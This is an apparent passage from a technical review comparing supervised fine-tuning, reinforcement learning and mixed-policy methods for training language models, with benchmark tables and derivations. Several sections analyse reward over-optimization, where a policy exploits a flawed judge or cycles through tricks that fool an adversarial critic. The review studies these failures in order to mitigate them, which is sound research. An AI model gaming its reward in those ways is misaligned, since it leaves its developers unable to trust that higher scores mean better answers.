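|---|---|---|---|---|
| After all four stages | 10.2 | 25.0 | 45.9 | 84.8 |
| Then multi-teacher distillation | 21.3 | 32.8 | 45.9 | 84.6 |
| Then self-distilled fine-tuning | 22.3 | 38.0 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Merged checkpoints | 14.8 | 36.2 | 16.5 | 74.6 |

Self-distilled fine-tuning recovered the most on multi-hop search questions, which require combining several facts, but it lost 31 points on instruction following. Two variants scored 53.8 and 54.0 on IFEval, so the loss wasn't specific to one data mix. The instruction-following specialist had scored 86.2, so poor demonstrations don't obviously explain the loss.

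The name "self-distilled fine-tuning" is misleading, because the specialists are separate models that each started from the base model. Their answers are outside data for the student, even though they come from RL-trained models and were filtered. The result therefore doesn't rule out that SFT is milder when it uses a model's own recent answers. It also fits the measured parameter changes, which were typically 3 to 7 times as large for SFT as for RL or distillation, and largest for self-distilled fine-tuning.

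Multi-teacher distillation gave the best balance of the three, but it had an advantage on IFEval because its teacher for instruction following was the final checkpoint, which was also the student's starting point. Distillation therefore preserved that skill. Training on search collapsed with plain reverse KL. Wang and colleagues fixed this by adding a forward KL term at positions where the teacher was uncertain, so that the student could still produce several reasonable next steps rather than just one. The same change might help preserve variety in writing, but they didn't test that.

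The paper's own method avoids much of the conflict by giving each subject its own small set of add-on parameters. It starts from a model fine-tuned on all the specialists' answers, freezes it, and trains each add-on with RL. This scored 21.0 on AIME, 38.6 on multi-hop search, 45.6 on telecom service and 85.0 on IFEval. The system chooses an add-on based on the tools and instructions in the conversation, which would be harder for a request that mixes subjects, such as a medical question inside a request for a story.

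## Can both be trained at once, and is that better than one after the other?

Mixed-policy methods train a model on demonstrations and on its own scored rollouts in a single stage, so that no later stage overwrites an earlier one. In mathematics, SFT followed by RL currently does better than the published mixed-policy methods. There is much less evidence on judged tasks. One mixed-policy method scored two or three points higher than SFT followed by RL in medicine and writing, but a simpler version of it scored well below both.

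The methods differ in how strongly the policy learns from a demonstration, and in whether that strength depends on the demonstration's score. This second difference matters more when the score comes from a judge than from an answer key, because demonstrations might protect the policy from the judge's mistakes.

### Adding a supervised loss to RL

The simplest way to combine the two is to add their objectives. InstructGPT's version, PPO-ptx, adds a term for ordinary pretraining text:

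$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

The first part is RL with a KL penalty. In the second, $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the weight on predicting it. OpenAI added the second part to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities during RL on human preferences. Increasing $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, was less effective, which makes sense because the penalty compares the two policies only on the RL prompts and can't directly protect abilities that those prompts never use.

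If demonstrations replace the pretraining text, the combined loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this loss on competition mathematics with verifiable rewards. The model learned faster than it did with SFT followed by RL. When 350 steps of SFT came before 150 steps of RL, performance dropped temporarily when RL began. They attribute this partly to RL erasing what SFT had taught.

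Their finished method, SRFT, trains on each demonstration with both losses and uses the policy's entropy to set the balance between them. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| SFT | 47.3 |
| RL | 49.4 |
| RL, then SFT | 37.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 52.5 |
| SRFT | 59.1 |

SFT after RL removed most of RL's gains, and adding a KL penalty during that SFT stage raised the average only to 38.3. The demonstrations came from other models, so the loss is consistent with the earlier finding that SFT causes the most forgetting when the model being trained didn't write the answers.

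A plain SFT loss doesn't depend on the score. If a hurried doctor tells the patient on warfarin to go to hospital but gives no reason, the SFT term keeps pulling the policy toward that reply, even after the policy has learned to write a better one. This independence from the score can be useful if the score is wrong.

### An SFT term as protection against a learned reward

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) gives a theoretical reason to keep an SFT term. Many reward models can fit a limited set of comparisons almost equally well. These models may give similar scores to answers like those in the data but very different scores to other answers. Optimizing against just one of them will therefore tend to favor answers that model scores too highly.

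They therefore train the policy to do well under the least favorable plausible reward:

1. An adversary chooses a reward $r$. It pays a cost $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r)$ for fitting the comparisons badly, and it tries to make the policy's answers look no better than a set of baseline answers. The baseline might be the preferred answers in the dataset. The policy solves

$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r) + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r]\Big)$$

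where $\eta$ sets the adversary's strength.

2. Under mild conditions, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter. For a fixed $r$, the best policy has the known form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and its average reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta\log Z$.
3. That formula also gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Averaging this over the baseline answers and subtracting it from $\beta\log Z$ cancels the $Z$ terms. Apart from a constant, $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\log\pi]$ remains.
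4. With the same substitution, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ becomes the DPO loss. The whole problem is now a single minimization:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{base}}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The last term is the SFT loss on the baseline answers. Adding it to DPO has the same effect as training against the adversary.

A small example shows the problem that the SFT term solves. There are three possible answers, with true rewards of 1 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. The data contain one comparison, in which $a$ beats $b$. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the probability of $b$ is zero, whatever the probability of $a$, so a policy that gives $a$ and $c$ 50% each minimizes it. The SFT term falls as the probability of $a$ rises, so the combined loss is lowest only when the policy answers $a$ every time.

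Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the resulting policy's true reward shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the answers a good policy would give. In experiments with 7-billion-parameter chat models, training with the added term outperformed DPO on two benchmarks where language models judge the answers.

The proof covers errors that come from having too few comparisons, but not bias in the comparisons themselves. If the people who made them always favored longer answers, every plausible reward would be higher for longer answers, and the adversary couldn't choose one without that bias. The preferred answers would also be long, so imitating them wouldn't help. Demonstrations from another source, such as doctors who never saw the comparisons, might help, but the theorem doesn't cover that benefit. It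 also doesn't cover a language model that judges by a written rubric, because no set of comparisons defines which other judges would have been plausible.

### Putting demonstrations among the rollouts

LUFFY, a method for mathematics, adds demonstrations to the GRPO group and computes their advantages in the same way as for the policy's own rollouts. Suppose an answer key scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, and a group has seven wrong rollouts and one correct demonstration. Without the demonstration, the policy would learn nothing from this prompt. With it, the mean score is 0.125, the demonstration's advantage is 2.65, and each rollout's is −0.38. Once the policy has mastered the problem and all seven rollouts are right, all eight scores tie and the demonstration has no effect. A judge's scores rarely tie, so the demonstration usually keeps some influence.

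GRPO normally multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy wrote it. For a demonstration, the denominator should be the probability $\pi_\phi$ that its author gave to the token, which is often unknown. LUFFY can set it to 1. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*, show what this does to the gradient for a demonstration with advantage $A^*$:

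$$\nabla_\theta\left(A^*\pi_\theta\right) = A^*\,\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

The SFT gradient has no factor of $\pi_\theta$. A gradient with that factor gives a token of probability 0.001 only a thousandth of the push that SFT would give it with the same weight. These unlikely tokens are often the ones the demonstration could most usefully teach. Chen and colleagues call this problem gradient starvation.

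LUFFY reduces the problem by replacing $\pi_\theta$ with $f(\pi_\theta) = \pi_\theta/(\pi_\theta+\lambda)$, which changes the factor in the gradient to $\lambda\pi_\theta/(\pi_\theta+\lambda)^2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the factor for a token with probability 0.001 rises from 0.001 to about 0.01, which is still only a hundredth of the SFT weight. The factor is largest, at 0.25, for tokens with probability 0.1.

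*HuatuoGPT-3* goes further with a method called OnePO. When a demonstration has a positive advantage and one of its tokens had a probability below 0.1, OnePO rescales the gradient to $A^*\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which is an SFT gradient multiplied by the advantage. Once the token's probability is a little above 0.1, clipping stops this update, and the token gets the ordinary GRPO update from then on. Much of the early training is SFT with a weight that depends on the score, although the paper calls its approach "RL-only".

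Chen and colleagues tested the correction with an invented drug, "AHA-Medicine". The demonstrations named it as the most powerful medicine of 2026, and a judge gave 0.5 for repeating the claim and 1 for recognizing that the drug was fictitious. The policy initially gave the tokens of the drug's name a typical probability of about one in a thousand. After eight steps of OnePO, that probability was close to 99%, but without the rescaling it had barely moved. With SFT followed by RL, the model learned to repeat the claim but never to question it, while with OnePO it reached the full score. Because the test used a single prompt, it is much stronger evidence for the account of the gradient than for any general claim about which method produces better reasoning.

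### Borrowed openings and switches

Prefix-RFT uses only the first part of a demonstration $y^*$ and lets the policy finish it:

$$y = (y^*_{<k},\;\hat{y}_{\geq k}),\qquad \hat{y}_{\geq k}\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y^*_{<k})$$

The RL update then includes the hybrid answer. On a mathematics problem, a good opening brings the policy close enough to a solution that it can sometimes finish correctly, which gives RL a success to reinforce. The opening gets no reward unless the final answer is right.

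With a rubric, however, a hybrid reply will score well even if the policy adds only filler, as long as the doctor's opening already tells the patient to go to hospital and explains why. If the group also contains ordinary rollouts, GRPO would reinforce the filler too. One remedy would be to compare only replies that share the same opening, so that differences in score come from what the policy wrote.

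HPT chooses between the two losses according to the policy's success on each prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \begin{cases}\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if every rollout fails}\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

HPT's switch is noisy. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight rollouts will fail in about 66% of groups, so HPT will mostly use SFT on a problem the policy can sometimes solve. ReLIFT works on a longer cycle. Like Yuan and colleagues' alternating method, it interrupts RL to run SFT on problems with low success rates.

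Neither switch transfers directly to judged tasks, because a rubric score has no natural point at which a reply counts as a failure. OnePO compares the demonstration with the rollouts instead. It keeps a demonstration only if

$$R(y^*) > \max_i R(y_i)$$

and otherwise trains on the rollouts alone. Chen and colleagues call this teacher retirement. It requires no threshold, but it leaves the decision to the judge.

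| Method | How a demonstration enters | What changes its influence |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-ptx | Separate loss on pretraining text | Nothing, the weight is fixed |
| DPO with an SFT term | Separate SFT loss | Nothing, the weight is fixed |
| SRFT | SFT loss and RL loss | The policy's entropy, and the score in the RL part |
| LUFFY | Complete answer in the group | Its score, and how likely the policy finds each token |
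| Prefix-RFT | Opening of a rollout | The score of the finished answer |
| HPT, ReLIFT | SFT on hard prompts | The policy's success rate |
| OnePO | Complete answer in the group | Its score, until the policy matches it |

### A human story among five rollouts

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to fiction, where all the reward for quality comes from a judge. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 human stories of up to 4,000 words, taken from 100 anthologies. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a matching prompt for each story and a reasoning trace that might have led to it. For each prompt, the policy wrote five stories, and the researchers added the human story with its artificial reasoning trace as the sixth member of the group.

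Gemini 3 Flash also judges all six. Its rubric awards up to 100 points for qualities such as narrative arc, character and voice, and deducts points for ten kinds of fault, including clichés, over-explanation and overwrought language. The training code rescales the total and subtracts penalties for output that is repetitive, empty or not the requested length.

The five rollouts get ordinary GRPO advantages. The human story, with reward $r^*$, gets

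$$A^*_t = \alpha_t\,\frac{r^* - \mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\sigma_\pi$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five rollouts' rewards, and $\epsilon$ is one millionth, to avoid dividing by zero. The weight $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 of 160 training steps and then stays there.

Suppose the rollouts score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the human story scores 0.8. The rollouts' mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.141. The best rollout is 0.2 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.2/0.141, or 1.41. The story is twice as far above the mean, but its advantage is also multiplied by 0.4, which gives 0.4 × 0.4/0.141, or 1.13. The story therefore has slightly less influence than the best rollout.

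If the mean and standard deviation were computed from all six scores, including the story's, as in LUFFY, the best rollout's advantage would fall to 0.68 and the middle rollout's would fall from zero to −0.34. The policy would learn less from its best rollout because the story scored higher.

The update also avoids gradient starvation at its start. POLARIS divides each token's probability by the policy's earlier probability for that token, so the ratio starts at 1 and the story's gradient is an SFT gradient with weight $A^*_t$. LUFFY also inserts complete answers, although Rajendhran and colleagues describe it as inserting partial openings, so the separate statistics and scaled weight are the more distinctive parts of POLARIS.

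### What happens as the rollouts converge

Rajendhran and colleagues included the human story partly because rollouts may get more similar scores as training progresses, which can stall GRPO. The story keeps the updates going, but its weight in the formula grows as the scores converge.

Suppose the five rollouts now score 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42. The mean is still 0.4, but the standard deviation is a tenth as large. The best rollout's advantage is still 1.41, while the story's rises from 1.13 to 11.3, more than twice the combined size of the five rollouts' advantages. If the rollouts tied exactly, their advantages would be zero and the story's would be 160,000.

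So $\alpha = 0.4$ scales the story's influence but doesn't cap it, because the quantity it multiplies has no upper limit. Clipping restricts how far one batch can move a token's probability, and optimizers usually normalize or limit the size of an update, so training won't necessarily break down. But if the judge comes to give all of a prompt's rollouts about the same score, the direction of the update would come almost entirely from the story, which in effect turns GRPO into SFT on that prompt. That prompt could also outweigh the others in the batch.

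A developer may want that if the rollouts are equally dull, but less so if they are equally good in different ways. Setting a minimum standard deviation or dropping the division would limit the effect. Without the division, the story's advantage would be 0.16 in both examples.

The human story's advantage can also be negative. If the rollouts score between 0.38 and 0.42 but the judge gives the human story only 0.3, its advantage is −2.83, and training makes the human writing less likely. This was probably uncommon in the actual run. In the final tests, a different judge, GPT-5.4, gave human stories 68.7 on the same rubric and the trained model's stories 52.1. Negative advantages would become common if the policy learned to write stories that the training judge scores higher than the human ones.

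### What the human stories added

Rajendhran and colleagues compared POLARIS with plain GRPO, which used six rollouts and no human story, and with SFT on the same human stories. GPT-5.4 scored the results on 180 new prompts with the training rubric (Story Quality) and a related one (EQ-Bench Longform). Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the results on LongBench-Write, a test that includes other kinds of writing.

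| Model | Story Quality, all lengths | Story Quality, 8,000–12,000 words | EQ-Bench Longform | LongBench-Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 | 67.1 |
| SFT | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.0 | 37.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 | 82.1 |
| POLARIS | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 | 81.2 |

POLARIS gained 33.6 points on Story Quality, and plain GRPO gained 31.2 without the human stories. The human stories added 2.4 points overall and 6.4 on the longest requests, which asked for stories two to three times as long as the longest training stories. But plain GRPO matched POLARIS on requests for 6,000 to 8,000 words and did slightly better on the shortest ones. Each method was trained only once, and the longest category has only 30 prompts, so the 6.4 points may be partly luck. However, plain GRPO had one more rollout per group, which should have favored it slightly.

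The SFT result is surprisingly bad. When asked for 1,000 to 2,000 words, the SFT model wrote about four times as much as requested. Its checkpoint came from just over one pass through the stories, and POLARIS also saw them about once. Training on the stories alone damaged the model, but training on them alongside scored rollouts did no visible harm, perhaps because RL corrected the problems as they arose. The SFT settings may also have been poor. The checkpoint was chosen by its loss on held-out demonstrations, as in the medical study where SFT brought the score close to zero.

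POLARIS shows that human demonstrations can be safely added to RL with judge-based rewards. It doesn't show that this beats SFT followed by RL, because it includes no GRPO run from an SFT checkpoint. A light SFT stage might also have worked much better than the one in the paper.

Two experienced editors or writers rated 60 pieces without knowing which model wrote them. On 20 prompts, POLARIS won 23 comparisons with the original model, lost 9 and tied 8. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate was 67.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 80%. Against Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times as large, its win rate was 51.2%, effectively a draw. The raters differed by an average of 1.13 points on a five-point scale, so these results are fairly noisy. The raters didn't read anything from plain GRPO, so their ratings support the whole recipe but don't show how much the human stories contributed.

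Training on demonstrations also creates a risk that the model will copy them. When given a training story's reasoning trace and opening words, POLARIS reproduced the next 2,048 tokens exactly in 6% to 7% of tests. It never did so in 500 tests with only the prompt. Some of the anthologies contain old stories that the model may have memorized in pretraining, so these tests don't establish that POLARIS caused the copying.

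### Two bugs in the baselines

In mathematics, many papers report that mixed-policy methods beat SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this advantage to two software bugs that weakened the SFT baselines.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, developers split a batch into smaller pieces, add up the gradients, and update the model. DeepSpeed can also keep the optimizer in the computer's main memory instead of on the GPU. From September 2024, that option passed on only the first piece's gradient and silently dropped those of the intermediate pieces. The bug affected several popular training programs built on DeepSpeed.

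The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, one of those programs, averaged the loss. It averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages. If one small batch has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, each token in the first counts five times as much as it should.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time and ran SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times for each version. The average score on six benchmarks was 48.3 with both bugs, 49.1 with only the averaging bug fixed, 53.4 with only the optimizer bug fixed, and 54.0 with both fixed. An independent program without either bug scored 53.8. The mixed-policy methods ran in software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug weakened only the baselines.

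The problem with SRFT was instead its SFT baseline's learning rate, which was ten times lower than in the other papers. Limozin and colleagues got an average of 48.3 with SRFT's settings and 53.8 with the usual ones.

They then ran RL from the corrected SFT models. The mathematics columns below show averages over six benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama. The other tests cover science and general knowledge.

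| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT (rerun) | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY (rerun) | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

Corrected SFT followed by RL scored 3.8 points higher than the best mixed-policy method on Qwen and 22.2 points higher on Llama. On Llama, corrected SFT alone beat all five competing methods. On the five benchmarks that Fu and colleagues used, the corrected sequence averages 62.5, ten points above the score they reported for SFT followed by RL.

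The sequence had a whole SFT stage in addition to its 500 steps of RL, while the mixed-policy methods had only 500 steps in total. But a version with only 50 RL steps still scored 55.6 on mathematics with Qwen. Limozin and colleagues estimate that this version needed slightly more than half as much computation as LUFFY and about two fifths as much as ReLIFT.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. Their LUFFY run scored 3.8 points below the published figure on Qwen. On Llama, the published runs used a simpler prompt template. None of this could plausibly explain a 22-point gap, but it makes the ranking on Qwen less certain.

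SRFT still scored higher outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9, mostly because of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Corrected SFT scored 24.6% on GPQA, about the same as guessing, and RL brought it back to 40.6%. SRFT's published score is 46.4%. Perhaps a separate SFT stage on mathematics lowers performance on other subjects, RL only partly restores it, and training on both signals at once avoids some of the loss. That would fit the earlier evidence on forgetting, but this explanation relies on one published SRFT score that nobody checked by rerunning the evaluation.

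Nor did anyone test a mixed-policy stage after a proper SFT stage. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that it might improve on both.

### Why the sequence won, and whether a judge changes that

A broken SFT implementation weakens SFT followed by RL whatever the reward, on stories and medical advice as much as in mathematics. Any claim that a mixed-policy method works better therefore needs a comparison with a well-tuned, correctly implemented version of that sequence.

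The cause of the large gap on Llama is less likely to apply to tasks without verifiable answers. Llama could solve few of the problems at first, so its rollouts earned almost no reward. Two of the mixed-policy methods never got above a 30% training reward in 500 steps, while RL after SFT started at about 60%. Gradient starvation may have made this worse, since Llama probably gave many tokens in the demonstrations a very low probability. A judge with a detailed rubric gives partial credit to poor replies, so the model can start learning from RL without a separate SFT stage.

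The experiments in *HuatuoGPT-3* fit this expectation. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 10,000 medical multiple-choice questions with verifiable rewards and 10,000 open-ended tasks with rubrics. GPT-5 Chat wrote the tasks, the rubrics and, in one set of runs, the demonstrations. GPT-4.1 graded the final models on HealthBench.

| Training | HealthBench | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
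| None | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| SFT | 30.4 | 4.8 |
| RL | 59.8 | 25.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 63.6 | 37.3 |
| OnePO | 65.4 | 39.1 |
| OnePO without rescaled gradients | 57.3 | 30.7 |
| OnePO without retirement | 52.7 | 18.6 |

RL alone nearly tripled the base model's score, whereas in mathematics RL often achieves little when the starting model is weak. Supervised fine-tuning and RL in sequence did better still, and OnePO beat the sequence by 1.8 points. With demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, a model that writes out its reasoning, OnePO led by 2.7 points, 67.2 to 64.5. In a smaller test on writing, with rubric rewards and a 4-billion-parameter model, OnePO scored 74.6 on WritingBench and the sequence scored 71.2.

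These leads are consistent but small. They are less than the 5.7 points by which the two bugs lowered SFT's mathematics score, and the tables give one score per method without showing how much scores vary between training runs. The training judge had learned from GPT-4.1's verdicts, and GPT-4.1 also graded the HealthBench tests, so a method that scored higher with this judge would score higher on the tests even if doctors saw no improvement.

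Combining the signals without OnePO's corrections was worse than RL alone. The version that never dropped its demonstrations scored 52.7, close to the 51.9 of GPT-5 Chat, which had written them. Chen and colleagues conclude that old demonstrations keep the policy close to its teacher. They also tried keeping a demonstration whenever it beat the rollouts' average score, or merely their worst score, and each looser rule gave worse results. Some of that harm must have another cause, because a demonstration that scores below the average usually gets a negative advantage, which pushes the policy away from the teacher. The cause may be the instability of making text less likely when the policy didn't write it.

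OnePO, which has the best mixed-policy result on judged tasks, became sequential during training. The policy learned from demonstrations early and from its own rollouts late, much like SFT followed by RL, except that each prompt switched over when the policy was ready. By the end of training, OnePO had stopped using nearly all of its demonstrations.

### Can demonstrations hold the policy back from a flawed judge?

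When answers are scored against a key, a demonstration that keeps the policy from scoring higher only hinders training. When a judge scores them, a higher score may come from better answers or from over-optimization, so the same pull toward the demonstrations can hold back real improvement or protect against over-optimization. The tests in mathematics couldn't measure any such protection, so they aren't evidence against it.

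OnePO is unlikely to correct the judge's errors, because a demonstration can't do that if its influence depends on the judge's scores. Suppose the judge overrates long lists of possible diagnoses. Once the policy learns to write such lists, its replies outscore the doctor's short and correct one, and OnePO stops using the doctor's reply just when it would be most useful. POLARIS has a similar weakness, since a human story that scores below the rollouts gets a negative advantage.

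The results from POLARIS suggest the same thing. During development, models trained on the positive criteria began to write overwrought prose, so Rajendhran and colleagues added a penalty to the rubric. They trained the final model with that penalty and on human stories, but human raters still found its language too heavy and full of jargon. The raters didn't judge a model trained with plain GRPO, whose prose might have been worse.

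An SFT term with a fixed weight, as in PPO-ptx or the DPO variant, keeps pulling the policy toward the answers in its data, no matter what the judge prefers. Running SFT before RL can give similar protection if the RL stage keeps a KL penalty toward the SFT model. That penalty keeps the policy close to all of the SFT model's behavior, including its faults, while an SFT term favors only the answers in the data. POLARIS and OnePO used no KL penalty, so once their demonstrations lost influence, only the rubric and the length of training limited over-optimization.

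Nobody has yet compared these options in a long training run against a judge with a known flaw, with people grading the results. Until someone does, a developer who wants demonstrations to act as a check on the judge should give them a weight that the judge can't change and choose them without using the judge. Mediocre demonstrations will then hold back a policy that has become better than they are, however.

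## Can example answers supply the reward?

Example answers can supply a reward for RL, but only one of the three main ways to do this has clearly outperformed SFT on the same examples in an open-ended task, as judged by a language model.

Many fields have plenty of good answers, such as published papers and prize-winning stories, but no judge that a developer could trust to score new ones. POLARIS and other mixed-policy methods use such texts in RL, but they still need a judge to score them. A developer can instead train a critic to tell expert answers from the policy's, reward reasoning that makes the expert's answer more likely, or use the examples to correct the judge.

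### A critic that looks for the expert

Under certain conditions, SFT is already a form of inverse RL, inferring a reward from the experts' answers, but it has no bad answers to learn from. An adversarial version uses the policy's own answers as the bad ones:

$$\max_\phi\min_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{experts}}\left[R_\phi(x,y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R_\phi(x,y)\right]$$

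The critic, with parameters $\phi$, scores answers using $R_\phi$. Training the critic widens the gap between the experts' average score and the policy's, while training the policy raises the policy's average score. If the policy's answers had the same distribution as the experts', the two averages would be equal under any critic.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) derive this game from maximum likelihood. They take the formula for the best policy under a KL-penalized reward, then look for the reward whose best policy gives the expert answers the highest probability. The gradient for that reward is the critic's gradient in the game above, divided by $\beta$. In theory, then, the game has the same goal as SFT, but it adds reasoning. The examples contain only finished answers, and computing an answer's exact probability would require summing over every line of reasoning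 that could lead to it, while RL only has to sample some of them.

Their method, RARO, trains one model in both roles:

1. The policy reads a question, reasons, and writes several answers.
2. The same model, now prompted as the critic, reads the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers. It reasons about them and names the better one or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and $\tau_c$ for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and $\tau_p$ for a tie. Any other verdict earns 0.
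4. Half of the critic's training pairs use fresh policy answers. The other half come from a store of all earlier ones.
5. A GRPO update with a KL penalty trains the model on both roles at once.

In mathematics, $\tau_c = 0.55$ worked best of the values tested. At this setting, the critic does better by declaring a tie whenever its chance of picking the expert's answer is below 55%. Without ties, it would have to guess between equally good answers, and the policy would learn from those guesses.

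The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, which isn't quite the same as identifying the better answer. If the doctor in the warfarin example ends every reply with "Take care now", the critic can rely on that sign-off until the policy copies it. The critic then has to find another difference, which might be the policy's missing sentence about bleeding. SFT would copy the sign-off too, but training against the critic at least shifts to the remaining differences once the policy has removed one.

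### What the critic achieved

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 chat models on Countdown, DeepMath and poetry writing. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to reach 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. Poetry is the only one of the three tasks without checkable answers, so GPT-5 scored each poem and also compared it with the expert's.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B (% correct) | DeepMath, 7B (% correct) | Poetry, 7B (score) | Poetry, 7B (% wins over expert) |
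|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 54.0 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 65.4 | 5.9 |
| DPO, expert answer preferred | 40.4 | 36.9 | 66.5 | 5.1 |
| RL, probability of the expert answer | 2.2 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 77.3 | 25.0 |
| RL with an answer key | 57.7 | 66.2 | – | – |

Without using an answer key as the reward, RARO achieved 94% of the gain that a key provides on Countdown and about 60% on DeepMath. The gap is probably because a critic can check a sum quickly but may have to solve a DeepMath problem to know which answer is right. Even DeepMath problems have a final result to compare, which a poem does not. If the policy reaches the same result as the expert, the two answers are hard to tell apart, so the critic is likely to call a tie and the policy is rewarded for being correct.

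On Countdown, much of RARO's lead over SFT comes from having a larger token budget for reasoning. The SFT model's accuracy stayed at 40.7% however many tokens it could use. RARO's was lower with 256 tokens, at 33.1%, but rose to 61.3% with 4,096. RARO also takes far more compute to train, since every step needs rollouts from both the policy and the critic.

The poetry result matters most here, and the difference between 25% and 5.9% is large. RARO's training reward came from its own critic, so the policy couldn't simply learn GPT-5's preferences during RL. But Cai and colleagues report no evaluation by human readers, and they didn't try RARO after an additional SFT stage.

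### How the game breaks down

The first version of the critic read one answer at a time and labeled it "expert" or "policy". As the policy improved, the critic was reduced to guessing, and its labels no longer provided a useful reward. RARO therefore has the critic compare two answers and lets it call a tie. On DeepMath with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method reached 41.3%, compared with 36.9% without pairwise comparison and 38.6% without ties.

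Removing the store of old answers reduced accuracy the most, to 35.4%, no better than SFT's 35.7%. The policy had learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks. A critic trained only on the latest answers forgets how to catch earlier tricks, so they work again. This is a form of over-optimization, and a fixed judge would have been vulnerable to it from the start.

These remedies didn't fully stabilize the poetry runs. Both players' rewards oscillated, and so did the validation score, although it rose overall. Cai and colleagues wonder whether some of the swings reflect several equally valid styles of poem. They kept the checkpoint with the best validation performance, which for poetry apparently meant the best scores from GPT-5. A developer without a trustworthy judge wouldn't know when to stop training if scores swung this much.

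A developer also cannot easily tell what criteria the critic uses. The critic writes out its reasons, but Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a stable rubric from them, and the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training.

### Labeling reasoning by the expert's conclusion

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to stop the critic from relying on style. Their examples include the experts' reasoning, and their critic gives each token a probability $D$ of belonging to good reasoning. It learns from two sets of texts:

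- The good set contains the experts' reasoning, plus any policy reasoning that reaches the expert's final answer.
- The bad set contains policy reasoning that reaches a different answer, plus expert reasoning into which they inserted errors.

Both sets therefore include writing by the policy and by the experts, so recognizing the author isn't enough to tell them apart. The reward for a token is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, and GRPO uses the average over the whole text. The method scores only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token. With the first two options, each unscored token gets the next available score.

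They tested three models on school mathematics, medical questions and a broad set of exam questions. The learned reward beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations, but that count uses the best of three scoring options each time, which favors the method. The wrong option could score far below SFT. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.1% after SFT, 85.8% after RL with a score on the last token, and 38.4% after RL with a score on every token.

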